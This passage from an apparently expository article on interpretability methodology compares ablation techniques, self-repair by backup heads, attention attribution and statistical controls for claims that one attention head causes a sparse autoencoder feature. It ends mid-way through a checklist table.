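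The rank correlations matter more for finding a feature's cause, because a method can exaggerate every effect and still put the right head first. Zero ablation's ranking of components by importance had the lowest correlation with counterfactual ablation's. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give similar rankings although they work in very different ways, which is some evidence against zero ablation's ranking but not proof, since nobody knows the true order.

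Li and Janson found further signs of spoofing in circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that should be enough for a task. Other researchers had worked out circuits by hand for the name task and for a task about choosing a later year. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation of everything outside the circuit, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and 70–85% less error than the handmade ones. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% and 42% less error. Since the handmade circuits came from careful study of the model, Li and Janson take the smaller gap as a sign that the older methods made those circuits look worse than they were.

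People can disagree about what counts as spoofing. A head may add a constant vector that later components rely on, as the imagined constant head does. Zero ablation removes that vector, while optimal ablation can put it back, so Li and Janson's measure counts the damage from removing it as spoofing. That makes sense if a head's role is to pass on information about the text. Someone who counts everything the head adds as part of its role would want to include the constant, as zero ablation does.

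Optimal ablation also needs some adaptation before it can help with SAE features. Li and Janson minimise the damage to the model's output. Suppose a researcher instead minimises the squared change in a feature's pre-activation, again counting only the direct path. The best constant contribution is then the average, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-a)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(c) + (\bar c - a)^2$$

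is smallest at $a = \bar c$. For a single feature, optimal ablation therefore has the same effect as mean ablation, and it too leaves the average unchanged. But the equation also suggests a better measurement. The variance that remains is the average squared change at individual tokens, and unlike a change in the average, it doesn't cancel out.

The texts must also include some on which the feature should be off. With equal numbers of probes and control texts, the repetition head's mean contribution is 2.95. Mean ablation then lowers the pre-activation by 2.75 on the probes and raises it by 2.75 on the control texts. The average change is still zero, but the squared change is about 7.6, compared with zero for the constant head.

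This also shows why mean ablation works better in Li and Janson's experiments than in the imagined case. They compare the model's output with and without the ablation on each prompt before averaging, so opposite changes can't cancel. Their prompts also contain different names, so averaging over prompts erases the name that a head should copy. Averaging over induction probes likewise erases which token is B, but it can preserve the signal that something has repeated, and that kind of signal is enough for feature 15289.

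### When the choice matters less

Zero and mean ablation often lead to the same conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits for six tasks in five models, including Gemma 2 2B. They measured each circuit's importance by zero ablation, and they report that their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

Part of the reason may be that Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The damage that comes from zeroing any component then appears on both sides of the comparison and partly cancels. Their results are also weak evidence about single heads, because they concern large groups of components, and in the Gemma 2 models one of their two search methods produced circuits that were more than 90% MLP blocks.

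A similar comparison helps a little with feature 15289. Zeroing head 2 had almost no effect on the feature, so the 57% drop from zeroing head 3 must come from something particular to head 3, whether that is a large contribution to the feature or a large share of the layer's output.

In other experiments, the ablation method did change the results. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation with a new method, peak ablation, on neurons in language and vision models. They report that the differences between the methods depend on the model and the setting.

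Li and Janson found that the choice of ablation made a large difference when they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. In these experiments, researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", remove the information about the subject, and restore the normal output of a few layers to see how much of the right answer's probability comes back. The earlier method removed this information by adding random noise to the subject's tokens, while Li and Janson used an optimal constant instead.

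The choice of ablation can also affect whether a cause looks concentrated or spread out. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token brought back at most 20.2% of the lost probability, and many other groups of layers appeared to help a little. With the optimal constant, restoring layers 30–34 alone brought back 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15–23 brought back only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The better replacement made the cause look more concentrated here, but less concentrated for feature 15289.

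### Matching the ablation to the question

Li and Janson note that two 2024 methods papers, one by Zhang and Nanda and one by Heimersheim and Nanda, recommend counterfactual ablation. According to the LessWrong author, Heimersheim and Nanda also consider mean ablation only slightly more principled than zero ablation. A counterfactual is appealing because it changes one thing about the text and keeps the rest, so the replacement seldom conflicts with what the other heads add.

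For feature 15289, a researcher could swap the first A in each probe for an unrelated token, so that the last token no longer repeats anything. They would then run the model on the changed probe, record head 3's output at the last token, and insert that output at the same position when running the original probe. In the earlier example, the feature would fall by about 55% if head 3 were a repetition head and stay the same if it were a constant head. The author already had matched control texts for scoring the features, so this would have been a small addition.

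Counterfactuals also have drawbacks, which Li and Janson describe. Someone has to design the changed text for each task, which takes judgement. Some behaviours have no suitable counterpart. It is easy to remove a repetition, but harder to find the minimal change that stops a text from being about pets. The replacement may also carry over information from the unchanged part of the text, which would make the head look less important than it is.

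One can also run the test in the other direction, by inserting the head's output from a probe into a control text. This would raise the pre-activation by 5.5 for the repetition head and leave it unchanged for the constant head. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, found that transfer is a demanding test of claims about what heads do. Quirke studied five families of computation in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some heads passed three common checks: ablating them damaged the behaviour, their activations encoded it linearly, and restoring them brought it back. But when Quirke inserted their activations into a different prompt, the computation routinely failed to transfer.

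These replacements answer different questions about a head and a feature:

| Replacement for the head's output | Question about the feature |
|---|---|
| Zero | How much of its activation depends on the head adding anything at all, constant part included? |
| Mean over the texts where the feature is active | Does it depend on how the head's output differs among these texts? |
| Mean over ordinary or control texts | Does it depend on the head doing something here that it doesn't usually do? |
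| The head's output on another text (resample) | Does it depend on the head's output belonging to this text? |
| The head's output on a minimally changed text (counterfactual) | Does it depend on what the head conveys about the detail that changed? |
| The least damaging constant (optimal) | How closely can a fixed output imitate the head? |

The counterfactual ablation is the best way to test the claim that head 3 makes feature 15289 respond to repetition, and a mean over control texts is a simpler substitute. Zero ablation is the right choice for other questions, such as what would happen to the feature if someone deleted head 3 from the model.

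## Redundant heads, earlier heads and indirect effects

Replacing a head's output with any other value can also change what later components compute. A small effect on the feature may mean that the head contributes little to it, or that other components compensated for the change. A large effect may come from a head that doesn't write to the feature directly but supplies information that another head uses. Removing heads one at a time doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

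### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem on the name-choosing task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They identified three name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which attend to the right name and copy it to the end of the sentence. They measured performance by the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. When they replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, the gap shrank by only 5%.

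After the removal, other heads wrote the right name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two copy the wrong name. They guessed that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors models that still work when any one part is missing.

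McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components made up about 70% of the drop in the top answer's logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that raised the logit more than before, and the rest from late MLP blocks that normally lower it but now lowered it less.

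In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the fall in that logit after resample ablation of the head. If a head adds 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2, other components have compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect.

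Part of the repair came from the final normalisation rather than from other heads or MLP blocks. The model normalises the residual stream before it computes the logits, and removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the normalisation amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The estimate doesn't apply to an SAE in the middle of the model, because the final normalisation comes after the SAE.

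All three studies measured logits, and McGrath and colleagues list whether features also show a Hydra effect as an open question. They probably do, since a later head responds to a change in the residual stream whether the researcher measures a logit or a feature. But the amount of compensation could be quite different.

### One fall, two explanations

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10, and removing head A lowers it to 9. Ten heads, including A, might each contribute 1, in which case no single head is the cause. Alternatively, A could contribute all 10, with a later head B as a backup that contributes nothing while A is present but 9 once A is removed. In that case, A is the only cause when the model runs without intervention.

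Further interventions tell the two models apart (B is another of the ten heads in the model with equal contributions):

| Intervention | Ten equal heads | One head with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Remove A | 9 | 9 |
| Remove B | 9 | 10 |
| Remove A and B | 8 | 0 |
| Remove A and freeze all later components | 9 | 0 |

Freezing a component means holding its output at the value from the normal run. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the total effect of an intervention, which includes everything that happens downstream, from its direct effect, which excludes the reactions of other components. With $f$ for the feature's normal activation, $a'$ for the replacement, and $m$ for the normal outputs of all other components $M$, the two effects are

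$$\text{TE} = f\big(\operatorname{do}(A=a')\big) - f, \qquad \text{DE} = f\big(\operatorname{do}(A=a',\,M=m)\big) - f$$

where "do" marks values that the researcher sets by hand. In the model with a backup, the total effect of removing A is −1 and the direct effect is −10.

Freezing works even if nobody knows that B exists, whereas joint removal requires guessing which heads to remove together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the difficulty in terms of logic gates. Two heads form an OR gate if either is enough for a result, and an AND gate if the result needs both. Removing components can't recover a complete OR gate, and restoring components in a disrupted model can't recover a complete AND gate. A search that uses only one of these methods will therefore miss some heads.

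*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for backups systematically. It measures the effect of removing each candidate head, first in the intact model and then after the suspected main cause has been removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 9 in the model with a backup and stays at 1 in the model with ten equal heads. The paper also proves that activations, gradients and the effects of removing single heads from the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

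Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they did similar damage by removing other sets of three heads, the figure dropped to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does.

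Removing the three name movers changed the gap between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals combined. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the heads their method had selected, the gap shrank sharply.

### Opposition that was there all along

The word "backup" suggests a reserve that switches on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present in the intact model. Instead of only removing a signal, they vary its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). At each strength, they measure how much a later component $r$ contributes to the model's answer, and they find that a straight line describes the contribution well:

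$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is a constant and $\gamma_r$ gives the response to the signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in normal operation. It opposes the signal less when the signal is weaker, which looks like repair to someone who only compares the model with and without the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and similarly small units on true-or-false statements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. A reserve that stayed off until the signal fell below some level would not produce a line. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the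 ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They had selected the units in the larger models because those units write words related to truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

The same result in the example could come from a counterweight, a later component that opposes head A's contribution. Suppose A contributes 10, a later component B contributes −9 in response to A, and other heads contribute 9. Removing A also removes B's opposition, so the feature again falls from 10 to 9. Removing A while freezing B at −9 brings the feature to 0, as with a backup. But removing both A and B leaves 9, whereas removing A and a backup would leave 0. A researcher who only froze the later components would conclude that A alone produces the feature, although the other heads contribute almost as much.

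A dormant backup can also follow the linear law. If $\text{own}_r$ is 9 and $\gamma_r$ is −9, the backup contributes nothing when the signal is at normal strength and 9 when the signal is absent. Gong and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Ahmad and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that compensation begins when the head is removed, but they do not dispute that compensation hides the removed head's importance.

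### What can compensate within a layer

The heads in a layer run in parallel, so a backup head must be in a later layer than the head it replaces. If the SAE comes directly after the replaced head's layer, a feature can recover only through a normalisation step such as Gemma 2's, the layer's MLP block, or the SAE's nonlinearity.

The MLP block is a serious candidate. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers' contributions to the residual stream partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, including Gemma, with a cosine similarity typically between −0.15 and −0.3. MLP blocks seem to do most of the cancelling, because their outputs tend to oppose both the previous MLP block's output and the attention output just before them. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next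 layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion.

That test was run on whole layers, so it's unclear how far an MLP block would offset the loss of one head in its own layer. The pattern was also absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

The SAE's nonlinearity can hide a drop in a feature's pre-activation without reversing it. For example, if removing a head lowers the pre-activations of many features together, feature F in a TopK SAE can stay among the $k$ largest even though its own value has fallen. If a researcher records only whether F is on, the head will seem irrelevant.

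These constraints help interpret the result for feature 15289, which hardly changed when the LessWrong author mean-ablated single heads in layer 12. The author suggested, among other explanations, that several heads can each activate the feature alone. But removing one of two such heads in the same layer would still lower the activation unless the MLP block or the normalisation compensated. The choice of tokens used to compute the mean is a simpler explanation.

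### Causes in earlier layers

The search for a head that causes feature 15289 also skipped the twelve earlier layers. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer, so 96 of the 104 heads that could have written the feature went untested, as did all 13 MLP blocks. A head in layer 7 could write the feature's direction into the residual stream, and unless something cancelled it, it would remain there after layer 12. Ablating every head in layer 12 might then leave the feature unchanged, so the results can't show that no head causes it.

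A wider search could begin with direct attribution, since one normal run gives the contribution of every head and MLP block to the feature's pre-activation. It could then exclude heads that contribute the same amount on repetition probes and control texts. Each of the 104 heads would then be ablated twice, once with later components frozen and once with them unfrozen. If the feature falls much further with them frozen, later components compensate for the head, whereas if it falls much less, the head works mainly through them.

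Joint removal is harder to do exhaustively, because the 104 heads form 5,356 pairs and 182,104 groups of three. The relevant groups may be larger still, since the name task involved three name movers and eight backups. Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this work because it only tests each remaining head with and without the suspected main cause. However, the researcher has to choose that main cause first, and there may be no obvious candidate if no head stands out in the intact model.

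A coding mistake can also lead to the wrong head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to "zero out" a head is to set part of the attention module's output to zero. By then the output matrix has already mixed all the heads, so this removes part of every head's contribution. Ablating a single head requires zeroing its own $z$ vector before the output matrix is applied.

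Even a correct search may find the cause of a feature that doesn't last. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones. An SAE on one layer can't distinguish these candidates from features that last. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a head could clearly cause a feature found after layer 12 that layer 13 mostly erases.

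### Writing a feature and controlling when it activates

In the name task, the name movers write the answer, but which name they write depends largely on four earlier heads in layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues found these heads with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. The four heads influence the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. When the researchers replaced this signal, the name movers attended more to the wrong name.

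Induction has the same structure. Suppose the induction head would contribute 10 to the "board" feature if all its attention were on "board". It puts 0.9 of its attention there, so it contributes 9. If removing the previous-token head lowers this attention to 0.1, the contribution drops to 1.

| Head removed | Fall in the feature | Fall with attention patterns frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 9 | 9 |
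| Previous-token head | 8 | 0 |

Ordinary ablation makes the induction head and the previous-token head look almost equally important. When attention patterns are frozen, only the induction head matters. Both results are correct, because the induction head writes the feature and the previous-token head helps determine when that happens. Anyone who names one head as the cause should say whether they mean that it writes the feature or that it helps determine when the feature is written.

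Kamath and colleagues developed a way to study what controls a head's attention. They use SAEs to write both residual-stream vectors in the attention score $x_i^{\top}\Omega\,x_j$ as sums of features, which splits the score into one term for every pair of features:

$$x_i^{\top}\Omega\,x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\,f_n(x_j)\;d_m^{\top}\Omega\,d_n + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

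Here $f_m$ is the activation of feature $m$ and $d_m$ is its decoder direction. A large term means that feature $m$ at the current token and feature $n$ at the earlier token together make the head attend to the earlier token.

In one example from Kamath and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward responded partly to names in general and partly to a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only in its effect on these heads' attention, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

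They also examined the earlier step, in which heads copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Those heads matched features for first names with features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so this step depends on content and not only on looking one token back. The analysis left out positional information, which may well also matter.

To connect attention to a particular feature, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head carries from a source feature $s$ at token $j$ to a target feature $t$ at token $i$ in the next layer:

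$$\ell_h = f_s\,f_t\,\big(d_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h d_s\big)\,A_{ij}^h$$

The formula is computed only between adjacent layers because the number of routes grows exponentially with distance. With eight heads per layer and the option to bypass each layer, there are 9³ = 729 routes across three layers. Because there are SAEs at each layer, every link passes through only one layer of heads. Like other measures based on decoder directions, the formula doesn't strictly show that the head makes the feature activate.

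In some cases, which feature activates depends on which heads carry the input. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a feature for plausible properties of things. If the question says "red", it activates a feature for discordant statements instead. Both features receive strong input from the word "banana", and differences in that input didn't explain which one activated. Different heads carried the input in the two cases. The combination of "banana" and "yellow" increased the attention of one set of heads and decreased that of the other, and "red" had the opposite effect. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to the heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

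Kamath and colleagues' method explains attention scores better than it explains final attention patterns, because they don't yet have an automatic way to find tokens that draw attention away from others.

Their induction experiment also suggests that other heads compensate when some stop attending, because they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that later heads start attending when earlier ones stop, but haven't studied this in detail. Rushing and Nanda had the opposite impression, that models don't seem to compensate for losing induction and previous-token heads, and they too describe their evidence as anecdotal. The models differ greatly in size, which may explain the disagreement. For now, a researcher who removes one induction head and sees little change in a feature can't assume that the head was unimportant.

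## What evidence makes a circuit claim convincing

Even an ablation that accounts for self-repair can mislead, because researchers usually search many pairs of heads and features for the strongest link. In a large search, the link that comes out strongest does so partly by chance.

### Searching for the strongest link

The LessWrong post took the highest-scoring of 16,384 features and then compared the eight heads of layer 12 on the same probes. If a researcher tested all 131,072 head-feature pairs with a method that has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 131 unrelated pairs would pass.

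Choosing the head with the largest measured effect also tends to overstate that effect. Suppose eight heads each lower a feature by 5%, and each measurement has a random error of about 3 percentage points. The largest of the eight measurements will be about 9% on average. If the researcher tests that head again on fresh prompts, its measured effect will be 5% on average.

Random error of this kind is too small to explain the 57% drop in feature 15289 after zeroing head 3. A bigger worry is that all the probes have the same format. A feature or a head could rank first because of something peculiar to that format, such as the short gap between repetitions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits can change with a new batch of similar prompts or with new wording. A better search method made circuits vary less from batch to batch. Rewording is harder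 to deal with, because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. A head and a feature therefore need confirmation on new prompts with a different format. The LessWrong author looked at feature 15289 on ordinary text but reported the head ablations only for the probes.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang used separate examples to choose and test attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on 100 examples. On another 100, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads.

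Fresh prompts can confirm that removing a head does damage, but not what the head is for. Removing the five heads did hurt copying, but the effect probably wasn't specific to copying. Four of the heads are in the first two layers and the fifth is in the last, so none of them are the induction heads in layer 5. Removing the five also hurt arithmetic. Copying suffered more, by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least that large. In a bigger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The same test did find a specific effect in DistilGPT2, a smaller model.

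Random heads are also a weak baseline. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for finding induction heads. The researchers ranked 784 heads by how much they attended to the right token, then ablated only the top 32 on separate prompts. They kept the eight with the highest lower bounds on their estimated ablation effects, which penalises heads whose large effects might be noise. They matched each of the eight with a control head from the same layer that had outputs of similar size but little induction behaviour, and they chose the controls without looking at the effects of ablating them. On 256 further prompts, ablating the chosen heads did much more damage than ablating the controls.

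*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) searches many features using a statistical method called knockoffs. The method compares each feature with an artificial copy that has the same statistical relationships to the other features but no connection of its own to the task. It selected 129 features while keeping the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10%. It tests only whether a feature is related to a task, not which head produces it, but a search over pairs of heads and features needs a similar limit on false discoveries.

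Researchers also have to record how they selected the heads. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of heads that supposedly carry a model's biases, reports trying to rebuild its own list of ten heads. The procedure described in the paper recovered only three, because the original selection had used an earlier labelling method and a different reference for the scores. With the original reference restored, the procedure recovered seven.

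### How concentrated the effect is

Even if a unit has a confirmed effect, it may be one of many units that do. To check, researchers can draw a concentration curve by ranking the units by importance, changing the top one, then the top few, and seeing how quickly the effect grows.

The LessWrong post tested the induction features of the SAE on Gemma-2-2B by removing them. Removing the top 5 lowered accuracy on the probes by 2.6 percentage points, and removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1. The model's normal accuracy was about 58%, so even the top 50 features accounted for only about a sixth of it. The rest may depend on lower-ranked features, or on heads after layer 12 that can detect the repetition independently.

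Removing the strongest single head lowered task performance by about 6.6 points, more than removing the top ten features together. The head must therefore affect the task through many features or through other routes. If it worked mainly through one of these features, removing that feature should have lowered performance by about as much as removing the head.

Removing random sets of 50 features lowered the score by less than 1 point. This was almost guaranteed, because only 100 of the 16,384 features are active on any given token, so a random set of 50 contains on average 0.3 active features. A fairer control would use features that are as active on the probes as the tested features, but are equally active on texts without repetition.

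A steep curve would also have needed careful interpretation. The author warns that an SAE can gather a signal that is spread out in the model into the few features that score highest, so concentration among features doesn't show that few heads are involved.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) reports an even wider gap between the feature that best indicates a conclusion and the features that carry it. In a typical prompt, a customer-service rule forbids refunds for suspended users, and the model has to decide how to handle a request. Li found that the model works out the conclusion while reading the prompt and stores it at later tokens, often punctuation marks, in the KV cache, which holds the key and value vectors of tokens already processed. In an SAE on layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, two features each separated the two possible conclusions perfectly.

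Li then set the best feature to the value it takes for the opposite conclusion. This scored about 0 on a scale where 1 means the decision switches completely. Setting the top 3 features scored 0.30, but going from 10 to 30 added only 0.04. One explanation is that a single token can't carry the whole decision. In a related experiment, Li replaced part of the residual stream at one token, and the reported figures imply that replacing all of it would have scored a little under 0.6. If the features were also set at one token, 30 of them captured nearly everything that token could contribute.

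In the same model, Li also replaced the outputs of the heads that read the stored conclusion. A dozen heads produced most of the effect, while random heads produced almost none, but the strongest head alone scored only 0.19. These results come from 12 prompts.

| Intervention | Effect as the number of units grows |
|---|---|
| Removing induction features, in points of accuracy lost | 5 features: 2.6; 10: 4.7; 25: 8.9; 50: 10.1 |
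| Setting features for the stored conclusion, with 1 as a full switch | 1 feature: about 0; 3: 0.30; 10: 0.50; 30: 0.54 |
| Replacing heads that read the conclusion, with 1 as a full switch | 1 head: 0.19; 3: 0.45; 5: 0.59; 8: 0.70; 12: 0.78 |

None of these curves measures how many heads produce one feature, but a researcher could draw one that does. Let $f$ be the feature's normal activation, $f_{-k}$ its activation without the top $k$ heads, and $f_{-\text{all}}$ its activation without any of the candidate heads. The share of the effect that the top $k$ heads account for is

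$$C(k) = \frac{f - f_{-k}}{f - f_{-\text{all}}}$$

If one head is the only cause, $C(1)$ is 1. If ten heads contribute equally, $C(1)$ is 0.1 and the curve rises by 0.1 with each further head. In the earlier example of head A and its backup, $C(1)$ is 0.1 and $C(2)$ is 1. The LessWrong author removed heads only one at a time, so there is no such curve for feature 15289.

### Parts that every task needs

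A head can have a large, reproducible effect just because almost everything the model does depends on it. Li and Subramani looked for this problem in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name-choosing task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

Li and Subramani found the circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, two automatic methods that refine attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut for estimating effects. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks, then defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. The circuits were consistent across examples. For the median model and task, 88.6% of an example's components belonged to the task's circuit with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with RelP.

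Li and Subramani then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 separate examples. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is missing. The specificity gap for task $A$ compares the damage from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five:

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 59 when another task's circuit is removed instead, its gap is 1 point. The average gap was 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. The RelP gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, and the gaps for the other three models were within about a point of zero. A researcher who tested only a task's own circuit would have found a large effect and could easily have concluded that the circuit was that task's mechanism.

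MLP blocks explain much of this overlap, so the result is weaker evidence about heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, only three of which were heads. One mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task, much like the multiple-choice head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Addition was an exception. Removing the components in its circuit that were not in another task's circuit took away 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on other tasks.

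Circuits of individual MLP neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they weren't consistent. In the median case, fewer than 5% of an example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons. The gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and on average only 17% of an example's features belonged to the task's circuit.

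Results from the name-choosing task suggest why features rarely recur across examples. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that most examples shared, the model still got every answer right. When they instead removed each example's most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from example to example. One head could contribute to many such features, as head 1.6 in GELU-2L does for hundreds of induction features. Its effect on one feature would then be weak evidence of its effect on the others.

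Li and Subramani kept the task fixed and compared circuits, whereas Huang kept the heads fixed and compared tasks. For a head H and a feature F, these comparisons answer different questions. Suppose ablations give these results:

| | Change in feature F | Change in feature G |
|---|---|---|
| Removing head H | −60% | −55% |
| Removing another head | −5% | −4% |

The column for F shows that H matters far more to F than the other head does, which supports exclusivity. But removing H lowers G almost as much as F, as the row for H shows, and this counts against specificity.

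Experiments that insert a head's output into another text also need controls. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a head in Qwen2.5-7B that mattered for calculations with clock times. Restoring the head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from an ablation. Quirke then moved its activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. An activation from another subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the corresponding answer by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something broader than the operation, although the first result alone looked like a transfer of addition.

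### When two methods find different circuits

A head's inclusion in one method's circuit is weak evidence about that head, because another method may leave it out. EAP-IG and RelP often chose different components for the same model and task, and their circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. This index is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of 24 components with that index share about nine. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks were more alike, with an index of 0.56.

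Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason to think there may be a real mechanism despite the disagreement. The models' task was to copy the word that had followed a five-word sequence earlier in the text. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed control set. They searched for a circuit three times for each of five Pythia models and each set of words, which gave 75 circuits. Each search removed connections between components as long as the model's output hardly changed.

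The circuits looked different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was only 0.39 for two circuits from the same band and 0.37 for circuits from different bands. Yet in every model, a circuit worked about as well on the test prompts from another run in the same band as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

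Connections found for only one band were also not specialised. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections shared by all five sets, accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as it did on the band where they had found them. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests found separate circuits in six models where ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components.

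Circuits didn't transfer perfectly between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which kept more connections.

Low overlap between two circuits can also mean that one method did worse, and different circuits are plausible versions of one mechanism only if both work. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their circuits with EAP-IG circuits of the same size and found Jaccard indices between 0.28 and 0.60. In the three largest models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while the original circuits recovered 79–99%.

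If many circuits work equally well, finding a head in one of them doesn't show that the model depends on that head. A head that appears in nearly all of them is a better candidate. In the largest model Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern were part of the core found for every set of words, although most individual connections varied. They did not test features inside components, so their result doesn't show whether different circuits would produce the same SAE feature in the same way.

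Their work also shows that studies can overstate a result by keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Many studies do this, and in these experiments it raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points. A test of whether head H is sufficient for feature F can go wrong in the same way if H also acts on F through later heads or MLP blocks.

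### A checklist for the five claims

The one-head-one-feature claim requires exclusivity and either contribution or necessity. The tests below assume that the researcher chose the head and the feature before looking at the test prompts, and chose an ablation that suits the question. They apply to one SAE, so they don't show whether the result would replicate in an SAE trained with another seed.

| Claim about head H and feature F | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
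|---|---|---|
| Contribution | H has a large positive term in F's direct attribution on fresh, differently built prompts | The term shrinks on those prompts. If it is just as large where F is off, H contributes but doesn't explain when F activates |
| Necessity | F falls sharply or switches off when H's output comes from a minimally changed text | F hardly changes, even with later components frozen to prevent repair |
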